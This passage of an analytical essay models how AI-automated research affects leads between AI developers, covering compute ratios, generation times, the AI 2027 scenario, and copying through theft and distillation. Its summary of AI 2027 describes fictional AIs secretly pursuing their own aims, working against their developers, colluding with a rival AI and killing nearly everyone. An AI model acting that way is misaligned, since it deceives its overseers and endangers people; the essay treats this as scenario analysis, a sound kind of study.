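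| 3 | 9 | 9 | 14 months |
| 6 | 19 | 10 | 15 months |
| 12 | 35 | 6 | 10 months |
| 24 | 46 | 2 | 2 to 3 months |

The leader makes a little over four years of AI progress in its first year, which is a fast takeoff by normal standards, but acceleration adds little to its lead. If the leader moved at a constant 8 times the old speed, its three-month lead would always equal a year of progress. Here the lead peaks at about 15 months of progress, then shrinks as the leader slows down. After two years the follower is still three months behind by the calendar, but the leader now makes less progress in three months than it did before automation.

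Forethought also tried starting the simulation earlier, with AI speeding up research gradually before full automation. The chance of ten years of progress within one year then rises to 32%, though partly because this version assumes a higher r and a more distant ceiling.

### When progress comes in generations

Under the growth law, progress is smooth and every small improvement immediately contributes to further research. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new AI system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that it changes what acceleration can do.

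Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square. If it grows continuously, it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If the gains instead arrive only at the end of each generation, and a generation lasts one unit of time, the quantity goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. This is faster than any exponential, but the quantity never becomes infinite, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true of any feedback loop with a fixed generation time, however strong the feedback.

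Growth can become infinite only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. If generations take 1 month, then half a month, then a quarter, and so on, infinitely many fit into two months, but if they take 1 month, then a half, then a third, then a quarter, no fixed period can hold infinitely many. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink anywhere near zero. Rewriting the programs around a model can take seconds, but designing a better main training run takes months, and improving only the fast parts probably soon stops helping.

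When generation time is fixed and two projects are less than one generation apart, the leader has better AI only part of the time. Suppose each generation takes four months and the follower is one month behind. The leader finishes a new system at months 4, 8, 12 and 16, and the follower finishes equivalent systems at months 5, 9, 13 and 17. The leader is therefore a generation ahead for one month in every four, and the two projects use equally good AI for the other three.

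Acceleration makes the one-month lead more valuable but does not lengthen it. If the systems improve as in the squaring example, the leader is 3 times as good as the follower from month 8 to month 9 and 43 times as good from month 16 to month 17. The two are equally good from month 9 to month 16.

A longer lead or a shorter generation time puts the leader ahead by more generations, or for more of the time. With four-month generations, a three-month lead puts the leader one generation ahead for three months in four, and an eight-month lead keeps it two generations ahead all the time. Projects six weeks apart, as the top US companies may be, could look far apart or equal, depending on when somebody checks. If the generation time falls to one month, even a one-month lead keeps the leader one generation ahead all the time.

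This is a simplification, because a leader keeps making progress between generations. It can fine-tune its current system and improve the tools around it, and it has already partly trained its next system. The two projects are equal only in the finished AI systems that do their research.

Companies could also shorten the generations somewhat. In Forethought's example, a company uses a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to cut training time to a third and spends the remaining tenfold gain on a better model. When Forethought added training time to its simulation, the results hardly changed. But the simulation treats progress as smooth, so it can't show a follower catching up with a leader between generations.

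If the generation time reaches a minimum, Forethought considers it quite plausible that each generation would then improve on the last by a constant factor. Growth would then be exponential, and much faster than today's, until it approached the ceiling. The lead would widen while the generations got shorter, stay constant during the exponential growth, and shrink near the ceiling.

A leader would have trouble knowing which of these phases it was in. Ord describes a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continues, growth never becomes infinite, even though the first few months look like the start of an explosion towards infinity. A leader one month ahead would have a lead equal to that month's growth, so its lead would increase by only about ten percentage points a month.

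## Adjusting for unequal computing power, with the AI 2027 scenario worked through

The growth calculations so far assumed two identical projects. Real projects have very different numbers of chips, and after full automation the project with more chips progresses faster. A follower with fewer chips than the leader therefore falls further behind every month, while one with more chips catches up and may finish first.

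### Why compute counts twice

While people do the research, extra chips allow more experiments but not more researchers. After full automation, they allow both, so a company that doubles its chips can run twice as many AI researchers and still give each as much compute for experiments as before.

In the growth law, research effort is L^α × C^(1−α). The number of AI researchers, L, is now proportional to S × C, because better software and more chips each let a company run more of them. That gives

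research effort ∝ (S × C)^α × C^(1−α) = S^α × C

so at any given level of software, the speed of progress is proportional to C^λ. If α and λ are both 0.5, doubling the chips makes software progress 19% faster while people do the research, and 41% faster once AI does it.

This result holds regardless of how severe compute bottlenecks are. Doubling the chips doubles both the labour and the compute for experiments, which doubles research effort no matter how well one can substitute for the other. Only λ, the allowance for duplicated work, affects the result.

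Suppose λ is 0.5, the leader needs 12 months to get from full automation to the ceiling, and the follower automates its research three months after the leader. With half the leader's compute, the follower works at 71% of the leader's speed and needs about 17 months. It reaches the ceiling about 20 months after the leader automated, so the three-month lead has grown to eight months. With twice the leader's compute, the follower needs only about 8.5 months and reaches the ceiling about two weeks before the leader.

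At Forethought's median λ of 0.6, the follower with half the compute would finish nine months behind instead of eight. If researchers never duplicated each other's work (a λ of 1), it would finish 15 months behind.

Comparing software alone also understates how well a follower with more chips is doing. A follower with twice the leader's chips needs software only half as good to run as many AI researchers.

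### Trading months against chips

The general rule is

final lead = L + T × (k^λ − 1)

L is the lead in months at full automation, T is the number of months the leader needs to reach the ceiling, and k is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. These are the results for a three-month lead, with λ at 0.5:

| Leader's time from automation to the ceiling | Final lead if the follower has half the compute | Final lead if the follower has twice the compute |
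|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 6 months | 5.5 months | 1.2 months |
| 12 months | 8 months | Follower wins by 0.5 months |
| 24 months | 13 months | Follower wins by 4 months |

A short transition favours whoever starts first, because an advantage in chips has less time to make a difference. If the lead is longer than the transition, the leader finishes before the follower starts, so the follower can't overtake with any amount of compute. In a long transition, a few months' head start matters less than who has more chips.

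By the same rule, a follower needs (1 − L/T)^(−1/λ) times the leader's compute to draw level at the ceiling. In a 12-month transition, a follower one month behind needs 19% more compute than the leader, one three months behind needs 78% more, and one eight months behind needs nine times as much. The top US companies are probably within three months of each other, so the one with the most chips could easily finish first even if it automates its research last.

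All of this assumes that the ratio of compute stays the same. A leader that earns more from its better AI could buy more chips, which would make its lead grow faster than the table shows.

### Who has the chips

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much compute each one has. The most detailed public breakdown is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a research supplement to *AI 2027*. It forecasts each developer's share of the world's AI chips, excluding chips that Google and Meta use for things like recommending videos.

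| User | Estimated share, end of 2024 | Forecast share, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Google | 6% | 16% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Meta | 4% | 6% |
| All Chinese developers of advanced AI | 2–3% | 12% |

OpenAI's 20% follows partly from an assumption that it will be the leading company in 2027. For most of 2026, Dean expected the leading company to have about 14%.

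China's total share was already around 12–14% in 2024, but Dean thought most of those chips were being used for other work. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, said it didn't have a great sense of how much compute China had, but that 12% still seemed reasonable. The US government may not know much more. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government would need something like identity checks on customers to find out how China is using its chips.

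Evidence on individual sites and chip production makes China look weaker than the 12% figure does. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. If two projects had only those sites, and λ were 0.5, the Chinese project would work at about a quarter of the American one's speed. A transition that took 12 months at Colossus 2 would take almost four years at Horinger. But large developers use many sites, so comparing these two is no substitute for comparing the countries' total capacity.

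Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, mainly because it is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Together, these ratios put Huawei's total output of computing power at about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it gets domestically, it would reach only about 11%.

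China's share therefore depends mostly on foreign chips, which Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent abroad. US export policy could change that share quickly. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it an amount of computing power that it could not produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

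A country can have far fewer chips than its rival and still be only slightly behind in models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States kept a large advantage in total compute. The prediction of parity was too optimistic about China, since CAISI later found a gap of six to eight months, but that is still small for a country with so few chips.

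### Total compute and research compute

The compute in the growth law is the compute a project uses for research, which can be a small part of its total. Dean estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used 4% of its compute for research experiments, 1% for running AI that helped researchers and 33% for serving customers. By the end of 2027, Dean expects a leading company to use 35% for experiments, 6% for running AI researchers and 13% for serving customers.

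This would raise research compute from 5% of the total to 41%, an eightfold increase without buying a single chip. A follower can use the same method to make up for a smaller total. If the leader has 14% of the world's chips and spends a tenth of them on research, a follower with 7% can match it by spending a fifth. The price is fewer customers or smaller training runs, and a company that depends on its customers for money may not be able to pay it for long. (Training runs also contribute to progress, so research compute is not a complete measure either.)

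A national total can mislead in the same way, because many rival companies may share it. Suppose that the leading US company has Dean's 14% of world compute, China has 12%, and the US lead is eight months at the start of a 12-month transition. If China put all its chips into one project, the lead would grow by only one month. If the best Chinese company had a quarter of China's chips, the lead would grow by 14 months, to 22. The quarter is invented, but the lead clearly depends a great deal on whether China pools its chips.

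Anthropic says that compute is what limits Chinese developers, and that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with these developers and wants tighter export controls. However, the rule also gives a lead of that size for an eight-month gap if the follower has between about half and a fifth of the leader's compute.

### The AI 2027 scenario

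*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China. It is a good test case because it gives dates, multipliers, compute shares and the size of the lead, so we can check whether they are consistent. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. They chose to be specific knowing that this made any particular prediction less likely to come true.

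In the scenario, China has 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI projects around DeepCent. By January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's software progress. In February, Chinese spies use an insider's credentials to copy Agent-2's weights from about 25 servers in less than two hours.

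OpenBrain then reaches four milestones in nine months. Kokotajlo and Lifland give each one a software progress multiplier:

- the superhuman coder, in March 2027, with a multiplier of 5 (the scenario itself uses 4)
- the superhuman AI researcher, in August, with 25
- the superintelligent AI researcher, in November, with 250
- artificial superintelligence, much better than the best people at every cognitive task, in December, with 2,000.

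The first number accounts for coding being about 100 times as fast. Most research work is not coding, so Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways fast coding would help with the rest. A company could run smaller experiments with fewer bugs and give all its compute to its most important experiment. Each gain is a factor of between 1.1 and 3, and together they come to about 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded down to 5.

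There is much less evidence for the two highest multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster their company would progress if everyone were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. For skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, the median answer was 3.25 times. A superintelligent researcher is by definition above the best person by twice the gap between the best and the median, which raises the multiplier about tenfold, from 25 to 250. The last step, to 2,000, extrapolates further from the same survey. Nobody has seen a researcher that good, so a lead calculated from these multipliers is only as reliable as the extrapolation.

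The multipliers are at least consistent with the scenario's dates. In each stretch they add up to roughly the number of years Kokotajlo and Lifland thought people would need without AI. The third column below shows the monthly totals, including the scenario's multipliers of 10 in June and 50 in September, with steady percentage growth assumed in between.

| Stretch | Time in the scenario | Progress from the multipliers | Median estimate for people without AI |
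|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 5 months | 4.4 years | 4 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 3 months | 24 years | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 1 month | 70 years | 95 years |

AI 2027 also says that by mid-2028, a century has passed inside OpenBrain's AI collective in six months. This figure probably measures how fast the AIs think rather than how much research progress they make, since a multiplier of 2,000 would produce 1,000 years of progress in that time.

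### Converting the scenario's leads

These are OpenBrain's leads over DeepCent, converted with the same multipliers. The last column counts all AI progress, with compute still growing at its old rate.

| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | Lead in months | Lead in software progress | Lead in all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.5 | 6 | 9 months | 7.5 months |
| August 2027 | 25 | 2 | 2.7 years | 1.4 years |
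| September 2027 | 50 | 2 | 4.7 years | 2.4 years |
| November 2027, if OpenBrain races ahead | 250 | 3 | 24 years | 12 years |

The calendar lead is much shorter in August 2027 than in mid-2026, but it contains more than three times as much software progress. From August to September the lead stays at two months, while the progress it contains nearly doubles.

Just before the theft, a six-month lead would have been worth about 13 months of software progress. Copying the weights cut that lead to nearly zero. Other US companies don't steal Agent-2, and in July 2027 they release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. Six months at that stage is worth 3.3 years of software progress, so they are further behind OpenBrain than DeepCent is.

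After the theft, DeepCent falls behind again because it has fewer chips. In August, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute and DeepCent has 10%. With λ at 0.5, a follower with half the compute does the same research at 71% of the leader's speed, so it falls about 0.3 months further behind each month. If the two were level in February, DeepCent would be 1.8 months behind in August and 2.6 months behind in November. AI 2027 puts the gap at two and three months. The match is close but slightly lucky, because the calculation ignores that people still do some of the research for part of that time and that a spy passes OpenBrain's secrets to DeepCent until August.

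The scenario's account of DeepCent's pace in August fits less well. DeepCent has a multiplier of 10 that month, and AI 2027 says it is moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks compute. But OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June, so DeepCent's two-month lag is enough to explain its multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland also define multipliers as if every company had OpenBrain's resources, so DeepCent's chip shortage should slow it further, to a multiplier of about 7, or 28% of OpenBrain's pace.

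AI 2027 says that progress in 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster than in its scenario, which would change how much time a follower loses by having less compute. In the scenario, going from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes nine months, and a follower with half the compute loses 3.7 months over that stretch. At a fifth of the speed, the same stretch would take almost four years and the follower would lose 19 months. At five times the speed, the follower would lose about three weeks.

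### The two endings

In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that the company's newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. The story reaches the press in October. OpenBrain is two months ahead, and a new committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The scenario splits into two branches at this decision.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. By November the lead has grown to three months, and China offers major concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask why they should stop when they are winning. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that if everyone could see that the United States would reach superintelligence three months early, China might consider something as drastic as attacking American data centres,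 or both sides might make a deal.

OpenBrain's lead is nominally worth decades of research, but the company never turns it into a victory over China because its next model, Agent-5, controls that lead and is secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepCent's AI is also secretly pursuing its own aims. The United States and China build up their weapons until the two AIs arrange a peace treaty that serves themselves. The AIs then replace themselves with a joint successor, which kills nearly everyone in 2030.

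In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, which had a multiplier of 70, and builds Safer-1, a more transparent model with a multiplier of 20. DeepCent keeps advancing in the meantime, so by December OpenBrain has lost its lead and the two companies' AIs are about equally capable.

OpenBrain regains its advantage when the President uses emergency powers to shut down the five next-largest US projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. In the past, a brilliant human idea could make up for a shortage of chips, but AI now does all the research on both sides, so China fears that it will never catch up. With λ at 0.5, DeepCent would need 27 months to do what OpenBrain does in 12, so the fear is reasonable. US cyberattacks also slow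 DeepCent by 25%, and later by 40%.

By February 2028, OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. Under the compute rule, a follower moving along OpenBrain's original path at 71% speed since the theft would have reached about 165, which is close to DeepCent's figure.

OpenBrain's multiplier was probably around 70 in January. If it then grew steadily, it passed 150 only about eight days before reaching 200. Those eight days amount to roughly four years of software progress. The fivefold advantage in compute should have produced a lead of about a month by then, so the scenario may include the extra work of building safer models.

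This ending also finishes with a bargain between AIs, but this time OpenBrain's AI actually works for its owners. It gets most of the resources in space because it is the stronger of the two. DeepCent's AI gets the rest and betrays China.

### What the authors have changed

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting method with the one described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Most of the delay came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before full automation, rather than from new evidence. A smaller speedup in the years before automation also makes a lead built up in those years worth less.

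The new model includes growth in a project's compute and gives more weight to how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments. Its results range from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until companies add more chips. After adjusting for factors the model leaves out, Lifland put the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence at 30% within a year and 60% within three years. If it took three years, a follower with half the compute would lose 15 months, which is longer than any current estimate of the gap between the United States and China.

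The forecasts then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update found that events were moving at about 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. At 75%, fully automated coding would arrive in mid-2027. The group also began to model the time needed to train each new AI system, which made very fast takeoffs less likely and so gives chips more time to affect the outcome.

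According to the update, the scenario was about right to put China six months behind, since the measured gap was seven months. But there was no sign that China had merged its AI projects. The group also doubted that US companies were as secure as OpenBrain is in the scenario, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI could not yet protect themselves against their own AI agents. The actual follower therefore probably has less compute in one place than DeepCent, and US companies are probably easier to steal from than OpenBrain.

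Later evidence suggests that the scenario's multipliers are not far off either. METR's autumn estimate for Anthropic, with AI responsible for 80% of the speed-up, implies that AI was making software progress about 2.4 times as fast. In the scenario, OpenBrain's models double the speed of its software progress in late 2026 and triple it in January 2027. The two baselines differ somewhat, and METR's range is wide, so this doesn't show that the later multipliers of 25 or 250 are right.

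*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another AI Futures Project scenario, describes a closer race. In early 2027, OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of two other US companies, and DeepCent is more than six months behind. If the transition took nine months, as in *AI 2027*, either American rival could catch up by the end with 27% more compute than OpenBrain. DeepCent would need at least nine times OpenBrain's compute.

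## Subtracting what the follower gets from the leader

Most of the calculations so far assume the follower does all its own research. Real followers also read the leader's papers, hire its staff, train on its models' output, and sometimes steal from it. Diffusion, the spread of advances from leader to follower, can erase a lead quickly. In *AI 2027*, a theft that takes less than two hours erases nearly all of a six-month lead.

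Diffusion limits a lead to the time that copying takes. Suppose the leader keeps an advance to itself for w months, and the follower then needs c months to copy it. The follower has the advance after w + c months, unless its own research gets there sooner. That gives

lead after copying = the smaller of L and w + c

where L is the calendar lead without copying. Take a leader that is three months ahead and makes software progress at ten times the old pace. If it keeps its advances secret for one month and the follower copies them in two weeks, the calendar lead falls to a month and a half, and the effective research lead falls from 30 months to 15. If it keeps them secret for four months, copying makes no difference, because the follower will already have got there alone.

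Published estimates of the gap between projects already include the effect of today's copying. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the abilities that Chinese models owe to China's own chips, talent and data from those they owe to the United States, through smuggled chips, training on American models' outputs, spying, returning staff, and the help that American models give to Chinese researchers. The gap of seven or eight months remains after all these gains from the United States, so subtracting them again would count them twice. The estimate needs correcting only if the amount of copying changes, for example if a theft shortens the lead or better defences lengthen it.

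### What each channel carries

A published paper gives its method to everyone on the same day, but not the chips, data or trained model that a follower needs to use it. This channel may narrow as the stakes rise. In the 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in the transition, still reading public research but hoarding their own. (Research that stays public helps both projects, which shortens the calendar lead when everything speeds up, as in Kokotajlo's car analogy.)

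Just knowing that something works can save months, because most things researchers try fail. If a project has ten promising directions and only one leads anywhere, a competitor's announcement can spare it from trying most of the other nine. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, by Tom Davidson, gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's announcement included a graph of how performance rose with the compute used for each answer, and Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Davidson says DeepSeek copied American training techniques and improved on them.

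Hints like this may become more valuable for a while, because AI systems are still poor at choosing what to work on, and the follower can copy that choice from the leader's announcement.

Chinese models came close to US ones with R1, but the gap widened again as the US companies advanced. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American think tank, takes the gap between the best US and Chinese models from a chart of Epoch's index. The gap was about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 when R1 came out, and about 9 by November 2025.

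People who change employers carry knowledge that nobody writes down, such as which experiments failed and why. They are useful as soon as they start work, but their knowledge of their old employer's research ends on the day they leave. If research runs at ten times the old pace, an engineer who spends three months between jobs misses what would once have been two and a half years of progress. Staff moves can also favour the leader. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* lists ease of attracting talent among the things that might lengthen a lead.

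Stealing a model's weights is much faster and gives the follower the whole finished model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Kokotajlo called it "quite plausible" that China would steal the weights of a leading US model, because industrial espionage of this type happens all the time. But the weights don't include the methods and data for building the next model, or the chips needed to run many copies. Similarly, the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still had to build the plants that made the fuel for a bomb.

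Smaller leaks already happen at the leading companies. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* describes two at Anthropic in a single week of 2026. One revealed that the company had an unreleased model, Mythos, that was larger than its Opus models and, Anthropic believed, far better at hacking. The other exposed the full source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Competitors learned from the first leak that a larger model was worth training, and they could immediately study the scaffolding exposed by the second, but neither leak gave them Mythos itself.

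### Training on the leader's outputs

The best-documented channel is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model takes a fraction of the time and money needed to develop the same abilities independently, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). In the same disclosure, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

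The numbers have grown a great deal since. These are the figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, with the daily averages they imply:

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
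| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

DeepSeek's daily average in July was nearly six times the total of about 150,000 exchanges that SCSP lists for it from the earlier disclosures.

Anthropic competes with these companies, but it isn't alone in accusing them. Ruberry reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) that OpenAI has accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI go further in their joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026), describing distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and saying that it significantly shortens development.

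The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but both came out more than six months after R1. The list may cover later versions of R1 and V3. Copying these two models can't explain how DeepSeek caught up with o1 in four months, so R1 is better evidence for the power of a hint than for that of distillation.

Distillation can begin almost as soon as a model is on sale. SCSP reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. The follower then has to collect enough answers, clean them and train on them, so the delay before it benefits is more likely to be weeks or months than days.

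What the follower gets depends on what the leader's model is willing to show. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. On Epoch's index, Fable 5 scores 163 and Kimi K3 scores 158. When Kimi K3 came out, analysts thought it could narrow the US lead to "weeks", as Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported. But British and American government testers found it far behind in hacking, and hacking is an area where Anthropic has given Fable stronger safeguards. A model that refuses to demonstrate a skill is hard to copy it from. (Moonshot may also just have cared less about hacking than about coding.)

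Z.ai did care about hacking. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to another US company's top model, which it thought was less well protected. Epoch estimates that GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind in cyber. That gap is about as long as usual despite the deliberate copying, though it might have been longer without it.

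Nobody has measured how many months distillation takes off the American lead. SCSP points out that benchmark scores can't separate Chinese engineering from copying. Ahmed writes that export controls, a crackdown on distillation and other pressures may put Chinese models up to nine months behind. The average lag is seven months, so a rough estimate is that those pressures together would add about two months. Distillation as a whole could shorten the lag by more than that if the crackdown only partly works. Other estimates of the lag are well below nine months, including the four months in a Mozilla report covered by Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, so the estimates differ by as much as the effect itself.

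Two months would matter far more after automation. If the leader made software progress at ten times the old pace, stopping the copying would add 20 months to its effective lead.

### Whitfill's fast follower

A follower can also use the leader's AI as a researcher, which may be worth more than using it as a source of training data. Parker Whitfill, who worked with Cheryl Wu on the elasticity between labour and compute, has used this to question the idea that self-improving AI will lock in a lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that it could do so for the US lead over China. Whitfill's argument has four steps:

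1. OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8.
2. OpenAI sells access to GPT-8.
3. A follower buys access and uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9.
4. The follower is now ahead, and has spent far less because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

The last step of Whitfill's argument needs an extra assumption, because OpenAI can also use GPT-8 to build GPT-9, and can start before it sells GPT-8 to anyone. If it waits a month before selling, and the two companies then work equally fast, it stays a month ahead. So the argument shows that a lead can shrink to the length of the wait, but not that the follower will overtake the leader.

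To overtake the leader, the follower has to work faster, which it could pay for with the money it saved. Under the compute rule, a follower that starts one month behind in a 12-month transition needs 19% more compute than the leader to catch up. If skipping two generations of research saves enough money to buy that much compute, Whitfill's conclusion holds. The follower would also run GPT-8 on OpenAI's chips, leaving its own chips free for experiments.

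Chinese companies already do some of this. Anthropic found that Alibaba had used Claude to develop its model-building systems, make training environments and research new model designs. SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. Neither company was supposed to have access, since Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

The leader has a few ways to respond, and the most effective ones cost the most. It could keep its best models for its own research and sell weaker general models, strong but narrow ones, or products that its AI has made. Anthropic and OpenAI already hold back their strongest models, and this seems to work so far. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which it restricts to selected organisations, and the distillation campaigns it has described all targeted models that anyone could buy.

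But holding a model back means giving up the income from it, and a company with a small lead may lose most of its commercial advantage. If a leader three months ahead sells each model three months late, its customers get nothing better than the follower's newest product. The *Review* warns that a project which hoards its innovations could lose so much money that rivals overtake it. Competition adds to the pressure to sell. Davidson thinks that two evenly matched US projects would both probably sell widely, while a single project would be able to refuse.

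A cheaper response is to limit how much each customer can use. Automated research needs enormous amounts of inference, so a cap would affect a rival laboratory long before most businesses. But the leader would still lose income from its largest customers, and a rival can spread its work over many accounts. Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

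The leader could also sell the model but forbid customers to use it for competing research. This costs the least revenue, because ordinary customers barely notice. Whitfill doubted that a company could enforce such a ban, legally or technically, and the evidence supports this doubt. Lawfare argues that the grey market for AI access is too lucrative to disappear. Punishing individual companies looks like a more promising deterrent, but the wider trade relationship between the United States and China limits this. In June, Reuters reported that the US government was about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but the government didn't do so.

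OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning so that competitors can't train on it, but customers can still use the finished answers to do research.

### Whether copying speeds up too

Davidson considers four objections to the idea that the leading country could outgrow everyone else. The most convincing, in Davidson's view, is diffusion, since other countries only have to copy what the leader has to discover. To prevent copying, the leader would have to block spies and hackers, restrict sales of its AI, and somehow keep other countries from taking its chips and robots apart.

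Preventing diffusion would also be expensive. AI labour is worth most when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell their AI abroad, and a government that stopped them would cut their revenue and might cause them to lose customers to Chinese companies. Davidson therefore expects a lot of diffusion unless the leading country makes a large, coordinated effort to prevent it, but is less certain about this than about any other part of the argument.

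Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments in August 2025, arguing that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If the leader's progress is 100 times faster than normal, a competitor that still needs months to copy a product will finish long after it is obsolete. He also expected leaks to become rarer, because once AIs do the research, no people will know the important secrets, and a human spy can't join a company of AIs in a data centre. He thought that stopping the AIs from leaking would be fairly easy, and that a leader deep into an intelligence explosion would be much harder to hack.

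Davidson accepted that spying and hacking would decline, but thought they probably accounted for only a small part of diffusion. Selling and publishing seemed more important to him, as with o1. He also asked why AI would speed up invention but not copying, since copying is the same kind of work with extra clues.

Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different followers. Kokotajlo's had only human engineers, while Davidson's had AI nearly as good as the leader's. This affects how much progress the leader makes while the follower copies an advance. R1 came four months after o1. Suppose a follower still needs four months to copy an advance, but the leader now makes software progress at ten times the old pace. In that time, the leader makes what would have been 40 months of progress at the old pace. If AI also makes copying ten times faster, the follower finishes in 12 days, and the leader makes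 only four months of progress by the same measure.

If two companies are three months apart, each view can be right at a different time. During the first three months, the follower hasn't automated its research, so copying takes about four months and isn't worth the wait. After that, it can copy as fast as the leader can invent, as long as the leader isn't still accelerating. If progress keeps accelerating, the follower's AI always speeds up research less than the leader's does. In *AI 2027*, the leader's multiplier for software progress rises from 10 in June 2027 to 2,000 in December, so in December a follower six months behind would be copying with AI that speeds up research 1/200 as much. Davidson conceded that a follower might well be too slow during an explosion like that, but noted that it would have equally good AI once the explosion ended.

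Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports Davidson's view of which channels matter most today. Replacing the staff would not stop distillation, because the follower needs only an account. Kokotajlo's best answer is that a leader would sell its second-best AI and keep the best for itself. This seems to be happening already, since the companies have models they haven't released.

The claim that AIs won't leak looks too strong, though. Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, doubted in 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI could protect themselves against their own AI agents. The leaks at Anthropic are weak evidence either way, because Kokotajlo's prediction is about companies that no longer rely on people.

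### A three-month lead, with and without a theft

The two companies from the beginning can show how much of a lead a theft removes. The leader automates its research on 1 January and the follower on 1 April. If the follower copies nothing and both have equal compute, the leader stays 30 months of progress ahead.

Suppose the follower steals the leader's model in the middle of February, halfway through those three months. The leader has made 15 months of progress since January. If the copy contained all of that progress and the follower could use it immediately, the follower would catch up with the leader and then advance just as fast.

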